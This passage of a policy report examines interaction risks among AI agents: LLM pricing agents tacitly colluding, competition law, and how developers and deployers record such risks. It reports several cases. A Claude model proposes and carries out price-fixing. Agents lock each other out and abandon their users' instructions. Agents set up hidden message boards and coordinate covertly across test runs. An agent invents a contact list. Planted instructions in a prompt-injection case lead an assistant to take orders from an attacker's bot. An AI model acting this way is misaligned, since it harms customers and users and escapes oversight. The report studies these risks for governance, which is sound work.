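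Poor information about price cuts protects them better. In a second result from Keppo and colleagues, the wholesalers' threshold is 3/(3 + 2*ρ*) if the other agent notices a price cut only with probability *ρ*. The threshold is 0.75 when the agent notices half of all cuts and 0.94 when it notices one in ten. Where prices are public, the agent will notice nearly all of them.

The condition shows that high prices can last, but not that any particular pair of agents will arrive at them. Only experiments or market data can settle that. Most experimenters report an index called the profit gain:

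profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Monopoly profit is what each seller would make if a single owner set all the prices. The profit gain index is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If each wholesaler would make £4,000 under competition and £6,000 under a single owner, an average of £5,000 is a profit gain of 0.5. A low score isn't always good for customers, because sellers also lose profit when they charge more than a monopolist would.

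### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

The modern evidence starts with an experiment published in 2020 by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action tends to earn. Two such programs, with no way to communicate, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, much as the theory predicts.

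Critics replied that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, during which competitors could exploit it. Others argued that some of the apparent collusion came from programs that had stopped experimenting too early.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. This pattern fits the test for an interaction risk. The economists had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. However, Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices can rise for everyone even when only some sellers have faster pricing technology.

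### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained when they are deployed, so one of the main objections to Q-learning does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or that the competitor was software.

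Fish and colleagues tested two prompt wordings in 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated the goal of profit. The gains were smaller when it pointed out that lower prices sell more units.

The agents may have raised prices partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to points in saved runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

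Several later teams reused this two-seller market, so their prices are easy to compare. A unit costs $1.00 to make, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues ran a mid-sized version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how much weight the agents' instructions gave to future profit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a smaller version of the same model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the comparison of the two wordings.

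| Agents | Average price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues: GPT-4, wording about lower prices | $1.69 | 48% |
| Fish and colleagues: GPT-5.2, wording about profit | $1.79 | 70% |
| Keppo and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 (32B), values future profit | $1.80 | 73% |
| Keppo and colleagues: the same model, ignores future profit | $1.47 | 0% |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*: DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | $1.67 | 43% |
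| Garra: DeepSeek-V3.1, wording about profit | $1.73 | 57% |
| Garra: DeepSeek-V3.1, wording about lower prices | $1.40 | −17% |

The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, two years after the originals, so newer models have not eliminated the problem. It also arises when sellers choose quantities instead of prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents divided the market between them in a game where firms chose how much of two products to make. The sellers in all these experiments could communicate only through their market decisions. Agents that could also exchange covert signals might do more harm.

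### Would it happen in a real market?

The last two rows of the table are the sceptic's best evidence, since a difference of a few words in the instructions moved the prices Garra's agents set from well above the competitive level to below it. An effect that depends so much on wording might disappear under ordinary business instructions, although a deployer choosing between two wordings would presumably keep the one that earned more.

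Telling agents not to collude is an unreliable fix. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that when agents were given this instruction, their profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, so customers paid more and sellers earned less. The larger GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. Huang and colleagues also found that sellers in their simulations often drifted back to high prices despite warnings when nothing in the market enforced the warnings.

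An agent's access to price data seems to matter more than what it reads about collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the deployment at a time. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full price history with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. Each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the sizes of their effects. Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect with two agents. The average price was 22% above the competitive level when both had full data, but 7% above it when one lost access to its rival's past prices.

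Most of these experiments have only two sellers, and collusion should get harder with more. If *n* sellers split a fixed profit, and one that undercuts the rest can take all of it for a week before profits fall to zero, the threshold for *δ* is 1 − 1/*n*, which rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.8 with five. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

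Those percentages probably make larger markets look more competitive than they were. They are all measured against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but more sellers would push that price lower. With the same costs and demand, it would be $1.33 for four sellers and about $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the four-seller price was about 23% above the competitive level and the five-seller price about 15% above it, although the five-seller markets never settled.

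Garra added a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level, and the two agents' prices fell below the competitive benchmark in all 14 runs. Some of that drop is ordinary competition from another seller, but the result is still encouraging for markets that new firms can enter easily.

Real sellers also use different software from one another. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices within 8% of the competitive level, while pairing a large language model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Lee tested variety more thoroughly, in four-seller markets with the cheapest current model from each of four providers. In those markets, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

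| The four sellers' models | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The most profitable market had two kinds of model, and the profit gain across all the mixed markets was not significantly lower than in the uniform ones. The GPT sellers look competitive by profit gain, but they charged the highest prices, well above what a monopolist would choose.

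It is also unclear whether Lee's results show collusion. In the theory, prices stay high because sellers expect to be punished for cutting them. But after the first 30 rounds, Lee's Claude and Gemini agents lowered their prices only about one time in five when a rival undercut them. A seller that dropped its price from the monopoly level to $1.50 while the others kept theirs would have raised its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices seem to have lasted largely because the agents stopped looking for more profitable ones, which is the old objection to the Q-learning results. Customers pay the same either way, but the difference matters when choosing a control, because one seller that keeps experimenting could bring down prices in such a market.

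The hardest objection to answer is that real markets have changing costs, uncertain demand and firms that come and go. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show which effect is larger. As Keppo and colleagues note, language-model pricing is too new for public data on a useful scale. The experiments show that ordinary profit-seeking instructions can produce high prices in a small, transparent market, but they don't show how likely that is elsewhere.

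Sellers nevertheless have a reason to adopt these agents that is unrelated to collusion. One of Bichler and colleagues' agents took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by charging less. A firm could sensibly buy such an agent to compete harder, then end up in a high-price market once its rivals had bought one too.

### What competition law covers

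Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. Competition law generally requires more than that. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, and European Union law likewise requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The two wholesalers' managers would therefore have broken the law if they had agreed on the high price by email, but they probably haven't if their agents reach the same price by watching each other.

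In the best-known American case on pricing software, the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, drew on private data from competing landlords. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' non-public data to work out current rents, and any such data used to train RealPage's models had to be at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues see their data-access result as support for the theory behind the case. But the agents in these experiments saw only prices that any shopper could see, so a ban on sharing private data would not have stopped them.

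State legislators have gone somewhat further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Plaintiffs' complaints also no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York passed a narrower law in October 2025 on software that coordinates residential rents. Two wholesalers that bought their agents separately and gave them only public prices would probably fall outside both laws. If they had bought the same product, a Californian plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

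*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that regulators presume reasoning agents collude unless a firm shows through behavioural tests that its agent doesn't. One argument for testing behaviour is that an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether it colludes. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, its profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but another model's estimate of the chance of collusion, based on the written reasoning, stayed between 32% and 34%.

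One objection is that this would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may legally follow a rival's prices. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult and unstable. That may be true of most markets, but the paper also describes petrol stations that silently match the prices of the station across the road, a practice it says has gone unchecked for years.

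### Why a seller would leave this out of its register

The first wholesaler might not notice anything wrong, because its agent is following instructions and its margins are healthy. To calculate the profit gain, it would need to know how customers respond to every possible price, which no real firm knows. Asking the agent might not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, even though GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments.

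Suppose the wholesaler's risk manager works it out anyway. Going back to the low price would cost the wholesaler £2,000 a week once the other agent followed. That £2,000 is profit from the same high price that harms the hospitals and the clinic, so a manager who recommended this control would be asking the company to give up money it is probably earning legally.

Choosing which seller should own the risk would also be awkward. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to set the high price, and the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them made more money from it. If the price leader owned the risk, the owner would be the firm that gained least of the three. Ownership could instead go to the firm that gained most, but that firm might only have followed the leader's price.

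Recording this risk in a register could also create evidence against the firm. Because the law depends on agreement and intent, lawyers in a price-fixing case look for emails and internal documents, and a register entry is an internal document with a date and a name on it. An entry stating that "our agent and our competitor's agent keep prices high" would show that the firm knew, though it doesn't prove an agreement. If the entry were still marked "open" a year later, it would also show that the firm had carried on regardless. Fish and colleagues report that one large law firm, Winston & Strawn, has advised clients to "not disclose publicly any information about pricing algorithms or pricing tools". The advice concerns public statements, but a cautious lawyer could easily extend it to a register that auditors and insurers might read.

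Leaving the risk unrecorded is also risky. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm could answer that criticism well if it had tested its agent, recorded the result and hidden rivals' prices from it. But if it had recorded the problem and kept the profit, it would be in a worse legal position than if it had recorded nothing.

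The most likely compromise is an entry about legal exposure, described as something like "regulatory action over pricing software". It would have a suitable owner in the legal department and a sensible control, such as keeping competitors' private data out of the tool. But it would cover only the risk to the wholesaler, so the legal department could truthfully mark it "closed" while both agents went on charging the high price. The risk to the hospitals and the clinic would have to go on a register kept by a body that doesn't profit from high prices, such as a competition authority.

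## Do AI developers' risk records cover interaction risks?

The company that trained the model inside both wholesalers' pricing agents doesn't sell gloves, so it has less reason than they do to leave a high price off its register. Developers of the most advanced models already keep risk records, and the law increasingly requires them to. Their safety frameworks set out the dangers they watch for and how they will respond, and their system cards describe how they tested a particular model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes regular risk reports.

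AI developers' risk records give little coverage to harm between different firms' agents. European rules direct developers to consider this harm but don't require an entry for it, and the American state laws don't cover most of it.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build on the model.

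The definition's wording about spreading fits interaction risks well, but the phrase "specific to" makes it harder to include them. Two simple programs that each bought gloves early whenever stock fell would empty the same warehouse. The Q-learning programs that learned to keep prices high weren't advanced models either, nor were the trading programs of 2010, which followed fixed rules. A developer could fairly argue that none of these risks is specific to advanced models. A regulator could answer that language models make them worse, for instance by making deals in plain English, and the definition doesn't settle the dispute.

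The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) gives developers a way to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models, not to the systems built on them, though developers should take account of other software "into which the model may be integrated". An appendix lists potential sources of systemic risk, including "'colluding' with other AI models/systems", "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". The first two phrases cover all three of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes.

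However, the Code defines a source as a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, so a developer doesn't have to record every source as a risk. It must always identify four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For anything else, the developer lists possible risks to health, safety, security, rights or society, examines their nature and sources, and decides which of them are systemic. A developer that considered collusion and reasonably judged that it was not systemic would have followed the procedure.

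Other passages in the Code support including interaction risks. It tells developers to consider whether a risk can set off chain reactions, and it lists economic security and critical infrastructure among the things at stake. It also stresses precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, as they are for nearly every interaction risk.

If a developer did identify an interaction risk as systemic, it would have to write scenarios, estimate the risk, decide whether it was acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. It would also have to assign ownership within the company and keep its records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the Code asks developers to publish only high-level summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risks, so outsiders may never learn whether such a record exists.

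### Three American laws with one definition

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and they define that term in almost the same words. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

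In the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the following:

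- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

One exclusion seems at first to rule out interaction risks altogether. It removes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", and another firm's agent is presumably other software. But it applies only "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". If two firms' agents cause a harm together, it can therefore be in scope for both developers. The list of conduct and the words "single incident" exclude far more:

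| Scenario | Catastrophic risk under the three laws? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering agents empty the glove warehouse | No | Buying gloves is not on the list of conduct |
| Pricing agents keep prices high for years | No | Charging a high price is not theft, and the harm builds up over many sales |
| Trading agents all sell shares on the same day | No | Selling shares is not on the list, and lost share value does not count as damage |
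| Copies of one model give many hospitals the same wrong dose, and 60 patients die | Probably not | An honest mistake is not on the list, and the deaths may count as separate incidents |
| Two developers' unsupervised agents together cripple a power company, causing $2 billion of property damage | Yes | A cyberattack is on the list, and both models contributed |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. When agents from two developers are involved, each developer could blame the other.

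Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in the country according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework and disclosure rules. Those rules concern only catastrophic risks, so an auditor would have no grounds to object if the developer's risk records omitted the glove shortage. The signed law's definitions still closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

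### What Anthropic's framework and risk reports cover

A developer can record more risks than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets thresholds for four dangers, none of which concerns interactions between agents. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one involves misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one involves the automation of research. The policy is limited to catastrophic risks, and its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It might cover a huge cascading failure, but it would not cover two wholesalers' prices.

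The policy does recognise that risk depends on more than one company. Anthropic says it used to promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, and that it changed this because of a collective action problem. If it now justifies going ahead partly on the ground that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, it must compare those models' abilities and safeguards with those of its own models. This comparison treats the models separately, so it wouldn't reveal a harm that arises only when they interact.

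In other respects the company's risk reports look much like a register. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, setting out the threats it has assessed, the evidence, the controls and the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three headings in the August report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Interactions between agents could be covered only under one of those headings, for instance if several copies of Claude helped one another sabotage research.

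These are one company's records, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may draw the line elsewhere in theirs.

### Tests among copies of one model

Anthropic knows much more about interactions between agents than its risk categories suggest. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities that Anthropic tested, but only as a measure of skill. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an Anthropic research article, describes the hazards that arose when the company put groups of Claude agents together.

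Copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

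Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When there was no private channel, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is less certain because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition. Distinguishing collusion from competition here requires knowing how high the prices were, which the article doesn't report.

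One experiment set up a conflict between three copies of the same model. Each had to convert one program into a different language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some locked the others out of their accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Each model went through 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce.

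Agents from one developer have also coordinated outside such planned experiments. During a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI agent used filenames to set up a hidden message board with other agents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. One agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. Cyberattacks are among the few interaction risks that the American laws could cover, if the harm were large enough.

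### Tests against other firms' agents

Anthropic acknowledges that real-world agents will have more varied backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes". Its experiments may therefore overstate how uniformly a real group of agents would behave, and could miss problems that arise only when different kinds of agents interact.

In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports five runs that included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It described the plan in its reasoning as "technically collusion" and then went ahead with it. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

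Testing Opus 4.8 only against copies of itself might have revealed no price-fixing, because no agent would have suggested it. Anthropic could have found this problem by testing two of its own models together, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's model to learn that GPT-5.5 refuses. Five runs are too few to tell how often any of this happens. *Agents of Chaos*, an academic study of agent safety, also warns that existing evaluations are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

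Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports results from Vending-Bench, including the effort setting at which Fable 5 performed best. The benchmark is poorly suited to detecting collusion because it scores business performance, which a successful cartel would improve.

### The case for the developer

A developer that hosts a model could compare failures across all its deployers, which no single deployer can do. Anthropic already looks for patterns across its customers, and the blogger Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes activity in seven areas, from fraud to weapons development, that the company detected and disrupted over about nine months. All seven areas concern misuse, so the report doesn't show that anyone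 is looking for harm between well-behaved customers' agents. Similar monitoring might find some of that harm.

Developers can also find rare faults more easily because they handle so many conversations. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one kind of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If a fault occurred in one output in 10,000, a deployer that checked 1,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a developer that checked ten million would expect to see it 1,000 times.

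The developer can also act on what it finds. Anthropic published the Fable 5 system card on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later, partly because it had changed how one of the model's safeguards worked. A developer can make such a change on its own servers, without waiting for customers to install it. If its agents were flooding job queues, it could train the model to wait a random time before retrying, so that copies stopped retrying at the same time. Otherwise every deployer would have to discover and fix the problem separately.

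The developer comes close to meeting ISO's definition of a risk owner for correlated failure within one hosted model, because it supplied the fault and has the authority to correct it everywhere. Its ability to change the model for everyone is also a hazard, since a bad update can reach every customer on the same day. This is another reason to put the risk on the developer's register.

### The case against

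A developer can see only its own model's side of an exchange with another company's model. If one hospital group's ordering agent runs on Claude and the other's on a GPT model, Anthropic and OpenAI each have at most half of the conversation, so neither could add up the two purchasing limits.

A developer may also lack information about its own customers. It processes the instructions that a deployer sends to a hosted model, but the hospital may set the 60-pallet limit in its purchasing software and never send it to the model. Customers' contracts may also stop the developer from reading the data it stores.

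Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover because the developer can't monitor or correct those copies after release. New York's governor acknowledged a similar limit when signing the RAISE Act. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated party could describe the limits of its knowledge.

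Even with full information, a developer could not always tell which behaviour to encourage. Hammond and colleagues' classification depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate, and a developer sells the same model to people who want opposite things. A readiness to make peace is welcome when three agents are fighting over one company's code, but among three glove sellers, a readiness to avoid price wars is how collusion starts. In some of Anthropic's coding runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a speed contest, and the losers gave up on their users' instructions. If those users had been separate companies, the two whose agents lost might reasonably have complained.

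A developer also can't set the rules of a market. It can't ration gloves, hide one wholesaler's prices from the other or limit how much every agent sells during a rush. If it tried to coordinate its customers, for example by using one wholesaler's private data to adjust the other's agent, it would be passing information between competitors, which can lead to an antitrust lawsuit like the one against RealPage. Competition between developers is another obstacle, because a hospital that wants never to run out of gloves may switch to a less restrained model.

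### Which part a developer can own

For most interaction risks, the developer controls how its model tends to behave, while other organisations control the setting in which that behaviour does harm. The developer's share of control is largest when every agent runs on its hosted model.

| Risk | What the developer can own | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure within one hosted model | The fault, its correction and the safety of updates | How heavily each deployer relies on that model |
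| Correlated failure across several developers' models | Its own model's errors | How far they overlap with other models' errors |
| Miscoordination at a handoff | Whether its model asks about missing details or guesses | The format of the messages |
| Depletion of a shared resource | Whether its model hoards or floods a queue | Quotas and the number of agents |
| Cascading failure | How readily its model accepts and repeats a false claim | How many other agents receive each message |
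| Tacit collusion | Whether its model seeks or accepts high prices when told to maximise profit | The number of sellers and the price data they can see |

In the earlier cascade example, each error reaches three recipients, and each recipient has a 30% chance of passing it on, so *R* is 0.9. That 30% depends partly on the model, so the developer can have a considerable effect on *R*. In Anthropic's tests of whether agents could work out that one of their sources was lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly when the source lied most often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

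Suppose a developer cuts the 30% to 15%. If all the agents run on its model, *R* falls to 0.45 and the average cascade shrinks from ten errors to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. If only one of every three recipients runs on it, *R* is 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.75, and the average cascade still has four errors. Even if all the agents used the better model, the deployers could undo the improvement without noticing by doubling the number of agents that receive each message, which would return *R* to 0.9 and the average cascade to ten errors.

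## What can deployers and platform operators record?

The number of agents that receive each message can undo a developer's improvements. One deployer may set that number, or it may result from the combined decisions of many. This depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three tiers the deployment is in: singular governance by one organisation, federated governance under agreed rules, or an open environment with no central authority. The least governance shared by any two interacting agents determines the tier. In open environments, the institutions that might keep a register mostly don't exist yet.

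Federated rules can come from the participants or from one central party. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks worked together on fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. On an online marketplace, the platform operator sets the terms and every seller accepts them.

Reid and colleagues identify who can apply which controls for each failure they describe, but they don't say whose register should hold the risk. Under ISO's definition, a risk owner needs authority over the risk. An owner can't use that authority without information, which suggests that the entry belongs with whoever can both see the failure and stop it.

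### When one organisation runs every agent

In mid-2025, four agents organising an event in the AI Village came to believe in a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. OpenAI's o3 mentioned the list and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a name suggesting a mailing list of 93 people, and the other agents took the file as proof. The four agents searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

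The false belief spread through the shared file system, so a reviewer who read only the agents' messages could have missed how this happened. Sage, the non-profit behind the experiment, could inspect both the files and the messages. It could have required every file to state its origin, and it could stop any agent, as it did when it eventually banned o3 for repeated fabrications. Sage could see and stop this failure, so the entry belongs on Sage's register. The agents already came from several developers, so mixing models had not prevented the problem.

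Within a large company, it may still be hard to tell which register should hold a risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a personnel agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up their access and a finance agent that sets up their pay. If each department keeps its own register, the risk of an error passing from the personnel agent to the finance agent could be missing from all of them. But the company has managers senior to all three departments, and the risk can go on a register at their level.

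### When customers send their own agents

A deployer can be wrong about which tier it is in. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might offer a £5 credit to anyone who complains three times about a late delivery. In a month with 1,000 late deliveries, perhaps 2% of customers persist that long, and the credits cost the shop £100. If all 1,000 customers send agents told to get compensation, the cost rises to £5,000, even though both sides' agents are working as intended and the shop hasn't changed its software.

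The shop may have classified its agent as a system under singular governance because it was the shop's only agent. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake. Once a customer uses an agent, the system includes one that the shop doesn't control. If the customer has signed in and the shop can rely on them to follow its terms, the two agents are under federated governance. If the customer is anonymous, the agents are in an open environment. Reid and colleagues also say an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but in this case the customers made the choice. The shop's register entry for compensation costs was accurate when written, but it depended on an unstated assumption that complaints come from people.

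An agent can also leave a governed environment while it is working. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security firm, planted hidden instructions in text that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, would read. The agent opened a new chat connection and began taking messages from a bot the researchers controlled. If an agent did this on a marketplace, its deployer would believe that the marketplace's rules still applied.

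Some deployers try to keep their agents from interacting with outside agents. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, buys software from many suppliers that now build agents into their products. By default, MSD confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's own products, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. Each supplier has tested its agents in its own products but may not have tested them across several companies' systems. The restriction makes MSD's risks easier to list, but MSD gives up whatever the agents could have done across those systems.

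### What existing deployer tools cover

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* is the most thorough guide for a deployer that runs all its own agents. It describes six failure modes, including easily overlooked ones such as agents' wrong assumptions about what other agents know. It recommends starting with simulations and gradually exposing the agents to real consequences. This guidance would help a deployer fill in the description and likelihood fields of NIST's template. The guide leaves out impact and treatment because they depend on the use, and it leaves agents under separate governance to future work.

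GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, offers a ready-made register. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls. Five of the risks concern agents affecting one another:

- errors that cascade from agent to agent
- attackers who intercept messages between agents
- feedback loops
- tasks that one agent gives to an unsuitable agent
- agents that use other agents to get around controls

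GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* presents the risk register as an organisation's central repository of risks. All five risks describe agents within one system, which fits this purpose. About six of the controls deal specifically with interactions between agents, for instance by checking messages against a fixed format.

Two other entries come close to the glove problem. They cover an agent that overloads a database or computer system with too many requests. The controls include a limit on how many queries an agent can send at once, but a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total. If ten agents may each send 20 queries at once to a database that can handle 100, they can overload it without any of them breaking the limit.

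The scoring method could also filter out interaction risks that somebody had noticed. Under GovTech's approach, set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), an organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls only to risks that reach its chosen thresholds. In a worked example about a research agent, thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduced 38 applicable risks to 10. A hospital group that scored the glove shortage by its effect on its own storeroom would probably give it a 1 for impact, and so need no controls for it. Scoring the effect on the clinic as well would keep the risk above the threshold.

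IMDA pays more attention to other organisations' agents. In May 2026 it added a section on miscoordination, conflict and collusion to its framework, giving the example of different organisations' pricing agents following one another to higher prices. It also acknowledges that testing gets harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. But it divides responsibility along the supply chain, advising deployers to settle obligations in their contracts with outside parties such as model developers and agent suppliers. The two hospital groups don't supply each other, so they have no contract in which to settle how many gloves each buys.

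The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* drew on more than 100 contributors from an open community of security experts. One of its ten entries covers cascading failures. The security firm Adversa AI quotes OWASP as saying that the entry "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults". This focus is right for an interaction risk because the original fault usually has an owner already. A deployer could copy the entry into its register, but would still have to work out what happens after an error leaves its own system.

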